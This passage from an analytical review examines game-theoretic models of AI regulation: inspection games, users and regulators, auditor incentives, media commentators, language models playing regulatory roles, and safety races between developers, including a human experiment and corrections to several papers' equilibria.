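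The scoring method is also lenient when the trend is smooth, because anyone who knows the emissions of 1949 and 1951 can estimate 1950 well. Fitting the games to the years up to 1980 and then predicting the next four decades would be a harder test. The ten configurations do not include an S-shaped growth curve without players, which would be another useful comparison. If that curve predicted emissions as well as the games did, the games' fit would not be evidence of strategic behaviour.

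Even so, this exercise is far more informative than the "empirical analysis" in many pollution papers. For example, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Tripartite Coordinated Governance Evolutionary Game and System Simulation Study*, model firms, the public and government regulators in China's Pearl River Basin. Their abstract reports that an empirical analysis with real-world data supports the theory. But in the paper, they assign values to the model "in accordance with real-world scenarios", simulate it in MATLAB, and leave verification with real data to later research.

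The abstract also says the analysis shows how governments can use incentives or penalties to make firms produce cleanly. But Gong and colleagues recommend a stable state with lenient regulation, and the government in their model pays subsidies and imposes fines only under strict regulation. For that state to be stable, the model requires clean production to be more profitable than polluting once the firm's loss of reputation is counted, and the public's enjoyment of taking part in environmental governance to exceed the cost of doing so. These conditions don't include subsidies or fines. The conclusion about firms therefore depends on an assumption about profits that field data could test.

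A convincing test of the inspection game would compare models that make different predictions about the same event. The table shows what four models from this and earlier sections predict when a legislature doubles a fine that is already larger than the gain from violating.

| Model | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed inspection rate, firms with different costs (Becker, Heyes)** | Unchanged | Fall |
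| **Inspectors respond to violations (Tsebelis)** | Halve | Unchanged |
| **Inspectors respond and keep the fines (Wang and Shi)** | Halve | Halve |
| **Watch list with fixed rules (Harrington)** | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Data on violations alone could not distinguish Tsebelis's model from Harrington's, and data on inspections alone could not distinguish Tsebelis's from Wang and Shi's. A researcher needs both for several years before and after a change in the fine, preferably including data from a region where the fine stayed the same. The violation figures should come from randomly chosen audits. The researcher would estimate the payoffs from the early years and some of the regions, then predict the remaining data before looking at it. A few AI developers under one regulator would supply too little data, so the first serious test will probably have to come from an industry with thousands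 of inspected sites.

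## Models with users, developers and regulators

In most of the models so far, a developer sells its product whether or not anyone trusts it. Alalawi and colleagues added users who can refuse to adopt an AI system. A refusal costs both the developer and the regulator income. They draw the same two main conclusions in their 2024 preprint and the 2026 journal version: regulators need an incentive to enforce the rules, and users can supply one by trusting AI systems only when the regulator is effective.

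### Eight outcomes and three equations

One user, one developer and one regulator play each round of the game. The user either trusts and adopts the AI system or does neither. The developer either follows the rules or breaks them, and the regulator either enforces them or does not.

The table uses numbers from the preprint's simulations. A safe system is worth 4 to a user who adopts it. An unsafe one is worth 4e, where e is at most 1 and is negative if the system harms the user overall. Adoption also brings in 4 for the developer and 4 for the regulator, whose funding depends on people using AI. Safety costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it has to punish a violator. The fine is 1.5. The last column adds a government reward of 2 for catching a violator.

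| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff | Regulator's payoff with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusts | Violates | Enforces | 4e | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Trusts | Violates | Does not enforce | 4e | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Does not trust | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
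| Does not trust | Complies | Does not enforce | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not trust | Violates | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Does not trust | Violates | Does not enforce | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let u be the share of users who trust AI, x the compliance rate and y the share of regulators that enforce the rules. As before, g is what a developer gains by violating (here the cost of safety), p is the fine and k is the cost of enforcement. The cost of punishing a violator is w. Without the reward, the replicator equations are:

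du/dt = 4u(1 − u)(x + e(1 − x))

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(puy − g)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(−k − wu(1 − x))

The last bracket is always negative, so regulators never gain by enforcing. They receive 4 whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement only adds costs. The fine does not appear in this equation, so raising it cannot give regulators a reason to enforce. Enforcement dies out, and then every developer violates the rules. Users all adopt unsafe AI if it is still of some use (e above 0), and none adopt it if it does net harm (e below 0).

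This bleak result follows from the baseline version's assumption that a regulator loses nothing when a developer gets away with a violation, which means that nobody holds the regulator to account. In the running example of the earlier sections, the regulator lost 5 in harm and blame from an undetected violation, and that was enough to make it inspect.

### Rewards for catching violators

The reward changes only the third equation. If r is the reward minus the cost of punishing, here 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, it becomes:

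dy/dt = y(1 − y)(ru(1 − x) − k)

When all users trust AI, u is 1 and the second and third equations are those of the inspection game. The violation rate cycles around k/r and the enforcement rate cycles around g/p. Both ratios are one third with these numbers, so compliance averages two thirds. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Compliance rate | Enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|
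| **None** | 67% | 33% |
| **Fine doubled to 3** | 67% | 17% |
| **Net reward doubled to 3** | 83% | 33% |
| **Cost of enforcement halved to 0.25** | 83% | 33% |
| **Cost of safety doubled to 1** | 67% | 67% |

Tsebelis's result therefore also holds in this model of AI regulation. The cycles are the closed loops of the inspection game, although Alalawi and colleagues call them a stable limit cycle.

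Users benefit on average from trusting AI only if the violation rate is below 1/(1 − e). If an unsafe system does three times as much harm as a safe one does good, e is −3 and the limit is 25%. Violations average 33% over a loop, so users gradually stop trusting AI and adoption collapses. Doubling the net reward cuts violations to 17%, which is low enough for users to keep trusting AI. This limit makes precise the preprint's claim that rewards work if AI is "not too risky" for users.

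The outcome also depends on the starting point. When unsafe AI does net harm, a state with no trust, no compliance and no enforcement is stable even with the reward. Nobody has adopted anything, so a regulator that begins to enforce finds nobody to punish. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) also applies replicator equations to AI companies, users and government regulators. Models of this kind can have more than one stable outcome, so modellers should run them from many starting points. This varies only the initial shares, so an error in the payoffs would still affect every run.

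Chance makes the no-trust trap worse. Alalawi and colleagues also simulated finite populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, whose members rarely try a new strategy. When unsafe AI does net harm, lasting trust never emerged in these simulations, whatever the reward. Any single player who leaves the no-trust state is worse off: a user by adopting unsafe AI, a developer by paying for safety, and a regulator by paying for enforcement. The loops, by contrast, repeatedly pass through periods of violation, when users can give up on AI.

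The preprint contains errors that matter to anyone who reuses its formulas. It lists as stable a state in which all users trust, all developers comply and no regulator enforces. But its own eigenvalue for developers in that state is +0.5, the cost of safety, so the state is unstable. A developer that stops complying saves 0.5 and is not punished. The preprint also gives a formula for a mixed state, in which all three shares lie strictly between 0 and 100%, but omits the cost of enforcement from the enforcement rate. With e at −0.1, the correct rate is 91%, but the printed formula gives 45%. The preprint also states that the mixed state requires a reward smaller than the cost of punishing, when the reward must be larger. These errors don't change the main conclusions, because the mixed state is unstable and the system would not settle there.

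### Users who trust only effective regulators

In the third version, users can see whether a regulator enforces the rules, and some of them adopt AI only if it does. A regulator that does nothing now loses its income from adoption. If a is that income (4 in the table), the first and third equations become:

du/dt = 4u(1 − u)y(x + e(1 − x))

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(au − k + ru(1 − x))

The second equation stays the same. Here u is the share of users who trust conditionally, and the others never adopt.

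The new term au removes the weakness of the inspection game. Even when every developer complies, the regulator earns 4 by enforcing and nothing by relaxing. Full trust, full compliance and full enforcement are stable together if the fine exceeds the cost of safety (p > g) and the income from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement (a > k). Both conditions hold easily with the numbers in the table, and neither depends on the reward for catching violators. The industry-wide fund in Liang and colleagues' carbon model similarly paid the supervisor for being strict rather than for finding violations.

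If enforcement costs more than adoption brings in, the model behaves like the inspection game again, but with fewer violations. When all users trust conditionally, the violation rate cycles around (k − a)/r instead of k/r. For example, if enforcement costs k = 5, as in the preprint's high-cost simulations, adoption brings in a = 4 and the net reward is r = 8, violations average 12.5%, compared with 62.5% without conditional trust. Alalawi and colleagues conclude from the high-cost case that governments should build their own capacity to assess AI systems, or subsidise organisations that do it well.

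Conditional trust can also reduce adoption. If enforcement is too expensive and unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, users who trust unconditionally adopt it and gain a little, while those whose trust is conditional gain nothing.

A bad state can also persist. Once enforcement has died out, conditional users never adopt, so they get the same payoff as users who never trust, and their share does not change. Enforcing lowers a regulator's payoff by 0.5 but, if every developer violates, brings an expected gain of 5.5 times the share of conditional users. A regulator therefore benefits from enforcing only if that share is above 9%. Below that, the system stays where it is under the replicator equations.

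Finite populations can escape a state with no enforcement or compliance, because a user who trusts conditionally does no worse than other users when nobody enforces. In a population of 100, a single conditional user has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over by luck alone. Regulators then gain by enforcing, and developers gain by complying. The reverse change is much less likely. With the preprint's numbers, a developer that violates under full enforcement earns 1 less than its peers, and its strategy has about a 5 in a million chance of taking over. This is why the simulations with cheap enforcement end in full compliance, even when unsafe AI is harmful. That optimistic result therefore depends partly on chance as well as on incentives.

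It also requires users to know which regulators are effective. Users may sometimes mistake an idle regulator for an effective one. When all developers comply, enforcement still pays if the income a regulator would lose by being idle exceeds the cost of enforcement. Users could be wrong about idle regulators up to 87.5% of the time at a cost of 0.5, but only 25% of the time at a cost of 3. Expensive enforcement therefore needs well-informed users, but tests of advanced AI are expensive and most users could not judge them. Alalawi and colleagues suggest creating public registers of AI models and asking regulators to publish their planned tests.

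With a single national regulator, users have no other regulator to compare it with, but they can still refuse to adopt AI products. It is doubtful that they would refuse products that their employers choose for them or that come built into other software.

### Auditors who can lose their pay

A government could also hire private auditors and pay them in a way that makes thorough work worthwhile. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A high-quality auditor invests in better tools and staff and detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time, but it loses 1 before any government payment. A low-quality auditor breaks even and detects nothing. The companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to be safe, but the government can't tell the two kinds apart.

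The model compares two ways of spending 1.2 per company audited. The first, which Bova calls an adversarial incentive, is a bounty for each unsafe company caught. The second, which Bova calls a vigilant incentive, is a payment to every auditor that the government takes back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives the auditor's payoff.

| Companies | Auditor | Bounty | Revocable payment |
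|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | High quality | −1 | 0.2 |
| **Always safe** | Low quality | 0 | 1.2 |
| **Always unsafe** | High quality | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| **Always unsafe** | Low quality | 0 | 0 |
| **Safe only under a high-quality auditor** | High quality | −1 | 0.2 |
| **Safe only under a high-quality auditor** | Low quality | 0 | 0 |

The bounty fails because the companies in the last two rows behave safely only under a high-quality auditor. That auditor catches nobody and loses 1, so it stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not fix this, because the auditor would still catch nobody. In Andreozzi's model, rewarding catches causes a similar problem when the inspector moves first. The bounty of 1.2 is also too small when every company is unsafe, because it would have to be at least 1.67 to cover the auditor's costs.

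The revocable payment rewards deterrence. Against the same companies, a high-quality auditor keeps its 1.2 and nets 0.2, while a low-quality auditor has to return the money. But the scheme does not make good auditing permanent. Under a good auditor, companies that are always safe behave just like these companies, so they can spread by chance. Low-quality auditors then earn 1.2, while high-quality auditors earn 0.2. Bova finds that auditors sometimes become complacent in this way and that unsafe behaviour returns for a time.

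The scheme also relies on the government to discover what the auditors missed. If it discovers only some missed violations, the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery has to exceed 1, the extra cost of good auditing. With a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover more than 83% of missed violations, and with a payment of 2, more than half. In Gujarat, engineers did this by repeating a fifth of the readings. For AI, Bova proposes that governments monitor incidents, but some failures may show up years later or never.

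Large payments keep auditors strict even where the risks are low and caution only delays useful products. Bova also found that cutting the number of AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefits of the payments, while cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference. The first finding matters more for advanced AI, which has fewer than 10 leading developers.

### Journalists as a source of information

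Conditional trust assumes that users learn which regulators are effective without giving up any payoff. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who investigate either developers or regulators and advise users whether to adopt. Investigating lowers a commentator's payoff but always produces correct advice. A commentator who doesn't investigate gives wrong advice with a fixed probability, 50% in the simulations. Correct advice improves a commentator's reputation and wrong advice damages it.

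When users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile if the probability of error multiplied by the total reputation at stake (the gain from being right plus the loss from being wrong) exceeds the cost of the investigation. With a 50% chance of error, the stake has to exceed 1 if an investigation costs 0.5, and 10 if it costs 5.

If commentators investigate regulators, full compliance is stable under this condition and the same two that apply with conditional trust. If they investigate developers, developers comply without regulators, who save the cost of enforcement. This is because a developer exposed as unsafe loses its whole income of 4 from adoption, far more than the fine of 1.5. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. Their simulations reach this state, and their table of eigenvalues implies that it is stable, but their written list of stable states omits it. The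 list instead includes a state in which developers break the rules and regulators enforce them, which the table shows to be unstable.

This result depends largely on fixing the error rate of commentators who don't investigate at 50%. If nearly all developers comply, a commentator can call every system safe without investigating and nearly always be right. Suppose that commentators who don't investigate do this, so that their error rate equals the violation rate. With a stake of 5 and a cost of 0.5, investigating is worthwhile only while more than 10% of developers violate. Once violations fall below that level, commentators stop investigating, just as inspectors do in the inspection game. Soft regulation would then need, as hard regulation does, funding that continues when there is nothing to expose.

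*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) gives users four strategies, which are to follow good media, follow bad media, always adopt or never adopt. This extension is useful because users may not know whose advice is reliable. But the paper's printed equations multiply each strategy's growth by an extra factor of one minus that strategy's share. With four strategies, this can make shares fall below zero, so the equations need correcting before anyone uses them for predictions.

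### Users who check for themselves

In *Trust or Check?*, users check the developer themselves, and each check lowers their payoff. Each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt, some never adopt, and others check the developer's behaviour every round and stop adopting if it is unsafe. Two other groups check less often. Users in one group check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row, and users in the other do so after three unsafe rounds. The paper defines trust as checking less often, which makes it measurable.

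Safe AI is worth 4 per round to both the user and the developer, safety costs the developer 0.5, and unsafe AI costs the user 0.8. In the main simulations, the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1, much less than the cost of safety. A compliant developer earns 3.5 per round. A violator earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from a user who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. If all other users adopt without checking, compliance is more profitable than violation once about 11% of users check.

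That 11% is hard to maintain because, when developers comply, users who check get a lower payoff than users who don't, and others copy the users who do better. Checking raises a user's payoff only when it avoids enough harm. Against a violator, it avoids nine of the ten bad rounds, a gain of 0.72 per round on average. If checking every round lowers the payoff by 0.1 per round, users are indifferent when the violation rate is 0.1/0.72, or about 14%. The strategy that checks less after safe rounds reduces that loss, so users are indifferent at a violation rate of about 7%.

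So users who check are playing the inspection game themselves. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 would cut the share of users who need to check from 11% to 6% and leave violations unchanged. The paper omits these mixed states from its list of equilibria on the grounds that they fall outside the possible range. But with the values it simulates, its own formula for the strategy that checks every round gives shares within that range.

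These states help explain the simulations. When checking costs little, developers comply. When it costs 0.5, compliance rises and falls in cycles. When it costs 1, which is more than the 0.72 it can save, compliance collapses and users stop adopting AI. Within the model, these results support well the conclusion that governments should make AI systems cheaper to check. Standard documentation and published test results would do this.

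The paper's other conclusion is that safe AI with universal adoption is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. This is true in the model, but there the penalty falls on every violator whose system users adopt. The result therefore does not address how a regulator finds violations, which is the problem the three-population model was built to study.

The paper also replaces imitation with Q-learning, in which each player keeps a running estimate of each strategy's payoff and usually picks the strategy with the highest estimate. Compliance then survives higher checking costs. When players choose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers still comply at a checking cost of 2. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so random choices alone keep about 6% of users checking at any moment, over half of the 11% needed. Faster learning has the opposite effect, and at four times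 the learning rate, every developer violates once the checking cost reaches 1.5.

### Language models in the players' roles

Since nobody has field data on these games, some researchers have asked language models to play them. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both old models by late 2026. In each game, three copies of the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator, without communicating. The payoffs came from Alalawi and colleagues' model, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 or 5 and unsafe AI either slightly beneficial (e = 0.2) or harmful (e = −0.1). Some games lasted one round and others ten.

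The two models disagreed about the central question. The table summarises the most common behaviour in one-round games.

| | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary trust, cheap enforcement** | Users mostly refuse, with some full trust and compliance when e is 0.2 | Close to GPT-4o |
| **Ordinary trust, expensive enforcement** | Users mostly refuse | Full trust, compliance and enforcement |
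| **Conditional trust** | More trust and compliance | No trust, compliance or enforcement |

Conditional trust keeps regulation from failing in the evolutionary model, but it helped with one language model and hurt with the other. In ten-round games, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among players played by Mistral fell and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, in games with conditional trust. With both models, most of these games ended with no trust, compliance or enforcement.

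Some choices reduced the player's own payoff. When e is 0.2 and trust is unconditional, a user earns more by adopting (4 or 0.8) than by refusing (0), whatever the others do. GPT-4o's users still mostly refused when enforcement was expensive, although that cost does not enter their payoffs. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that attitudes in the training data, such as public distrust of AI companies, influenced the choices alongside the payoffs. Another possible explanation is that the models misread the long list of payoffs.

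Balabanova and colleagues ran the same two models on their four-player game and printed the full prompt. The prompt briefly describes what regulators, developers, users and commentators do, then lists the payoffs for all sixteen combinations of choices. It tells the model to maximise its rewards and reply only with Option A or Option B. Users adopted, regulators mostly did not enforce, and commentators investigated when the reputational benefit was high. When commentators investigated regulators instead of developers, developers violated more often than the evolutionary model predicts.

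The neutral labels are meant to stop words like "trust" from influencing the answer. But in the printed example, Option A is the cooperative choice for all four players, so a model that tended to pick the first option would look like a responsible developer, a diligent regulator and a trusting user. Swapping the labels in half of the games would be a simple way to reveal this tendency. The prompt also doesn't include which option means adopting or enforcing, so the model has to infer this from the numbers.

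Even a perfect match with the evolutionary model would be weak evidence about real regulators. As in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, the players never see a more successful peer to copy, so the games cannot test imitation. The quantities being compared also differ, since Alalawi and colleagues' finite-population results give the share of time a population spends in each state, while the language-model results give the share of games in which each combination occurred. Pham and colleagues found that seven language models followed no shared policy in an AI race, which is a further reason not to treat any one model as a stand-in for human decision-makers.

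Language models are better suited to two narrower jobs. Before paying human volunteers, researchers can use them to check whether a game's written description is clear enough for a reader to find the best choice. Researchers can also test how AI agents would behave if companies or agencies let them make such decisions, though the differences between GPT-4o and Mistral Large suggest that the test would have to be repeated for every new model. To study imitation, an experimenter would need many agents per role and would have to show each one a peer's choice and payoff between rounds. The experimenter could then compare the share of agents that switch at each difference in payoff with Schlag's rule.

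## Competition between developers

In the models described so far, a developer's income does not depend on how fast its rivals move. Yet fear of losing to a faster rival is an obvious reason to skip safety work. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this pressure as a race. The model has no regulator among its players, so it tests whether developers who copy each other would choose safety on their own.

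### Rounds, speed and a prize

Two developers race to dominate some field of AI. A developer that follows the safety rules needs a certain number of rounds to finish. One that skips them moves s times as fast and saves the cost of safety. In each round, the two share a small market income in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they finish together. A developer that always skips safety risks a setback that wipes out its gains, and one that skips safety half the time runs half that risk.

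In the paper's main example, a safe developer needs 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000 and s is 1.5. The income from individual rounds is small enough to ignore for now. Two safe developers win 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, so without a setback they each earn 75 per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, or 150 per round, and its rival gets nothing. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round if the risk of a setback is 60%.

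| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 60 | 30 |

A developer earns more by skipping safety whatever its rival does, so the practice spreads by imitation. But when both developers skip safety, they earn 30 each instead of the 50 each they would earn if both were safe.

In many repeated games, players can protect cooperation by copying each other's last move. Han and colleagues include a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, but this strategy makes no difference in a short race. By the time the developer retaliates, its rival is half a step ahead, which is enough to win.

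### The three zones

Two thresholds divide the possible levels of risk into three zones. Unsafe development is better for both developers if the risk is below 33%, because 75 × (1 − risk) is then more than 50. In general, this threshold is 1 − 1/s.

Above the other threshold, imitation favours safety. In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, a safe developer meets each kind half the time and averages 25, while an unsafe one averages 112.5 × (1 − risk). Safe developers therefore earn more if the risk is above 78%. The general formula for this threshold is 1 − 1/(3s).

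Han and colleagues call the range below 33% the innovation zone, where developers skip safety and are better off for it. In the compliance zone, above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. In the dilemma zone, between 33% and 78%, all developers would be better off with safety, but imitation leads them to skip it. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone.

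Both thresholds rise with the speed advantage, and the dilemma zone becomes narrower.

| Speed advantage (s) | Unsafe development is better for both below | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| **1.2** | 17% | 72% |
| **1.5** | 33% | 78% |
| **2** | 50% | 83% |
| **3** | 67% | 89% |

The narrowing is less reassuring than it looks, because in the model the benefit of skipping safety outweighs a 60% chance of losing everything if it triples a developer's speed.

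More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five developers and s at 1.5, the lower threshold stays at 33% but the upper one rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that developers imitate each other. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

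### What the thresholds assume

The formulas ignore the income from individual rounds, which is reasonable in a short race. With the paper's values for that income and for the cost of safety, the exact thresholds are 34% and 78%. In a very long race, round income matters more than the prize, and the dilemma reverses. Safety then costs a developer half its income, so both developers do better with unsafe development when the risk is below 50%. But developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move displace unsafe ones when the risk is above 25%. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking when the risk is between 25% and 50%.

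The 78% threshold also depends on comparing the strategies in an evenly split population. When the population is large and developers rarely experiment, this comparison shows which strategy is more likely to spread by chance through the whole population. It doesn't show that developers who all start out unsafe will become safe. Even with a risk of 90%, a developer facing an unsafe rival earns 7.5 per round by being unsafe and nothing by being safe. Under the replicator equations, safety spreads at that risk only once about 18% of developers have adopted it.

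The most questionable assumption is that developers compare payoffs per round. This makes a prize worth 50% more if the winner reaches it 50% faster, which would be sensible if an equally valuable race began as soon as the last one ended, but is less plausible for a race that happens once. If developers instead compare their total earnings from the race, two safe developers get 5,000 each and two unsafe ones get 5,000 × (1 − risk) each. Unsafe development is then never better for both, so the innovation zone disappears. Imitation favours safety when the risk is above 67%, whatever the speed advantage.

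### Fines and rewards within a race

In a short race, penalties that reduce only a developer's current income have very little effect. In the model, an unsafe developer that is exposed earns nothing in that round. The probability of exposure does not appear in either threshold, because the developer can still win the prize.

A penalty has to be large relative to the prize. In the table above, where the risk is 60%, imitation favours safety if unsafe developers pay an average fine of more than 20 per round. Over a race of 67 rounds, this adds up to about 1,300, or 13% of the prize. If inspectors catch only half of the violators, each fine has to be twice as large. The calculation assumes that a developer can still pay after a setback has wiped out its gains.

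*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties that developers impose on each other. A safe developer slows an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share technology with it, but loses some of its own speed too. When s is 1.5 and the punisher gives up 0.75 of its speed to take the same amount from its rival, the threshold at which imitation favours the punisher over the unsafe developer falls from 78% to 67%. If the punisher can stop its rival completely, the threshold falls to 33%, even though the punisher stops too. The punishment works because a safe developer facing an unsafe one would lose the race anyway.

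Safe developers can reward each other with help that speeds up the recipient, such as by sharing knowledge or staff. If the help adds 1 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, the threshold also falls to 67%. But safe developers who accept help without giving any do better than those who give it, so the givers remain rare. Han and colleagues find that, in the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, unless rewards slow the giver considerably and have a much larger effect on the recipient.

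In the innovation zone, powerful punishment that burdens the punisher little suppresses risk-taking that would have left developers better off, whereas rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high. Regulators will often not know the risk. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues acknowledge that data on the risk and on the gain from taking it are usually missing early in a technology's development. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose punishing only developers that break a safety pledge.

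### The race with human players

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, introduced in the first section, is an online version of this race. In each round, a safe player moved forward one step and an unsafe player 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

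The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. A winner's chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. A winner who had a setback lost every point from the race. Players who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers the 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The last column of the table gives the prediction that Pham and colleagues report for an evolutionary model with strong imitation.

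| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Predicted unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| **60%** | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| **90%** | 136 | 56% | 2% |

As the first section reported, the preregistered comparison of 60% with 90% found no difference. The researchers also measured participants' attitudes to risk before the race by having them choose among six gambles, but these attitudes did not predict their choices in the race.

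People in the 10% group chose unsafe development more often than people in the other two groups, and the difference was significant in simple tests. However, the researchers added this group after seeing the first results and recruited it months later. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference in unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and allowed for similar behaviour within pairs.

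In an exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other predictors of unsafe choices. The table compares their main regression with the statistical model they had preregistered to test risk attitudes. A positive coefficient means the factor makes an unsafe choice more likely. In the first three rows, each coefficient applies when the players are level and their other last moves were safe.

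| Factor | Main regression | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's last move was unsafe** | 0.61 (p = 0.002) | 0.28 (p = 0.057) |
| **Own last move was unsafe** | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.62 (p < 0.001) |
| **Each step ahead of the rival** | −0.30 (p = 0.048) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |
| **Own first move was unsafe** | 0.22 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

A coefficient of 0.61 means that an unsafe move by the rival multiplies a player's odds of making an unsafe choice by 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The effect is clear in every version of the main regression but weaker in the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline. Part of the larger coefficient may therefore reflect pairs that settled into risky play early on, rather than reactions to the rival's latest move.

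The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although it gave the paper its title. After two safe moves, a player who is one step behind is unsafe about 57% of the time instead of 50%. This effect is barely significant, and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the first move. The effect of race position also depends on the player's last move. After an unsafe move by the player and a safe one by the rival, the coefficient for being ahead is −0.30 + 0.47 = 0.17, so players who are ahead are slightly more likely to skip safety. In a simpler regression without these interaction terms, race position has no significant effect.

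None of these factors explains much of the variation in individual choices. The main regression's pseudo-R² is only 0.04, where zero would mean that the predictors add nothing to the model's fit.

### Weak imitation and payoff-driven predictions

The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to these results has four strategies. One is always safe and another is always unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. A parameter called the intensity of selection sets how strongly payoffs influence which strategies players copy. At the reference value of 2, a player who sees a strategy earning 10 points more copies it almost every time. At the best-fitting value of 0.01, the chance of copying that strategy is 52.5%. A difference of 50 points, half the prize, raises the chance to only 62%. Players in the fitted model also switch strategies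 at random 5% of the time.

If payoffs had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common. The model would then predict exactly 50% unsafe choices at every level of risk, because each strategy has a counterpart with safe and unsafe swapped. The observed averages are only 6 to 14 percentage points higher. A noisy model can easily fit three averages this close to 50%, so the fit is only weak evidence that these four strategies are the right ones.

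The experiment's results fit the sharp thresholds much less well. In this game, participants earn the total from the whole race, and the method used for the 78% threshold puts the switch to safety at a maximum risk of about 66%. The groups facing maximum risks of 60% and 90% were on opposite sides of that threshold but behaved alike. With selection as weak as in the best fit, a fine that moves payoffs just past a threshold would barely change behaviour. Players would copy the better strategy 90% of the time only if it earned 220 points more, which is over twice the prize.

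These estimates may not hold for people with more experience. Each participant played a single race and had no chance to copy successful players. Weak selection in the fit could mean that people care little about payoffs, or only that they had no time to learn which strategy earned the most. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having people play dozens of races with new partners and showing them what others had earned. If behaviour moved towards the predictions in the earlier table, the thresholds would describe how experienced players eventually behave.

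### From volunteers to companies

The participants were anonymous, had two minutes for each decision and could lose only a few pounds. A company's board has more at stake and can take months to commission forecasts, so it may respond to payoffs more consistently than the participants did. But the experimenters told participants their exact risk of a setback, which a board would not know. That uncertainty could make a rival's behaviour influence a board even more.

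Companies also face consequences that the game leaves out, including lawsuits and lost customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable products can change the outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the comment that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. A public and regulatory backlash could hurt every developer, including careful ones, so developers have a reason to police each other. The study includes a suggestion that they do this through a jointly owned insurance company.

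Developers may also share the prize more evenly than in the model. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues note that most existing models assume the winner takes everything. They mention joint safety testing and proposals to share extraordinary AI profits as ways to make development less of a race.

The game differs most from reality in who bears the harm. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the winner, which makes second place attractive. If the maximum risk is 90%, two players who are always unsafe expect 6.8 points each. A player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind an unsafe rival, never faces the risk and expects 16.6 points. A company that came second would have no such protection if the winner's system caused a disaster.

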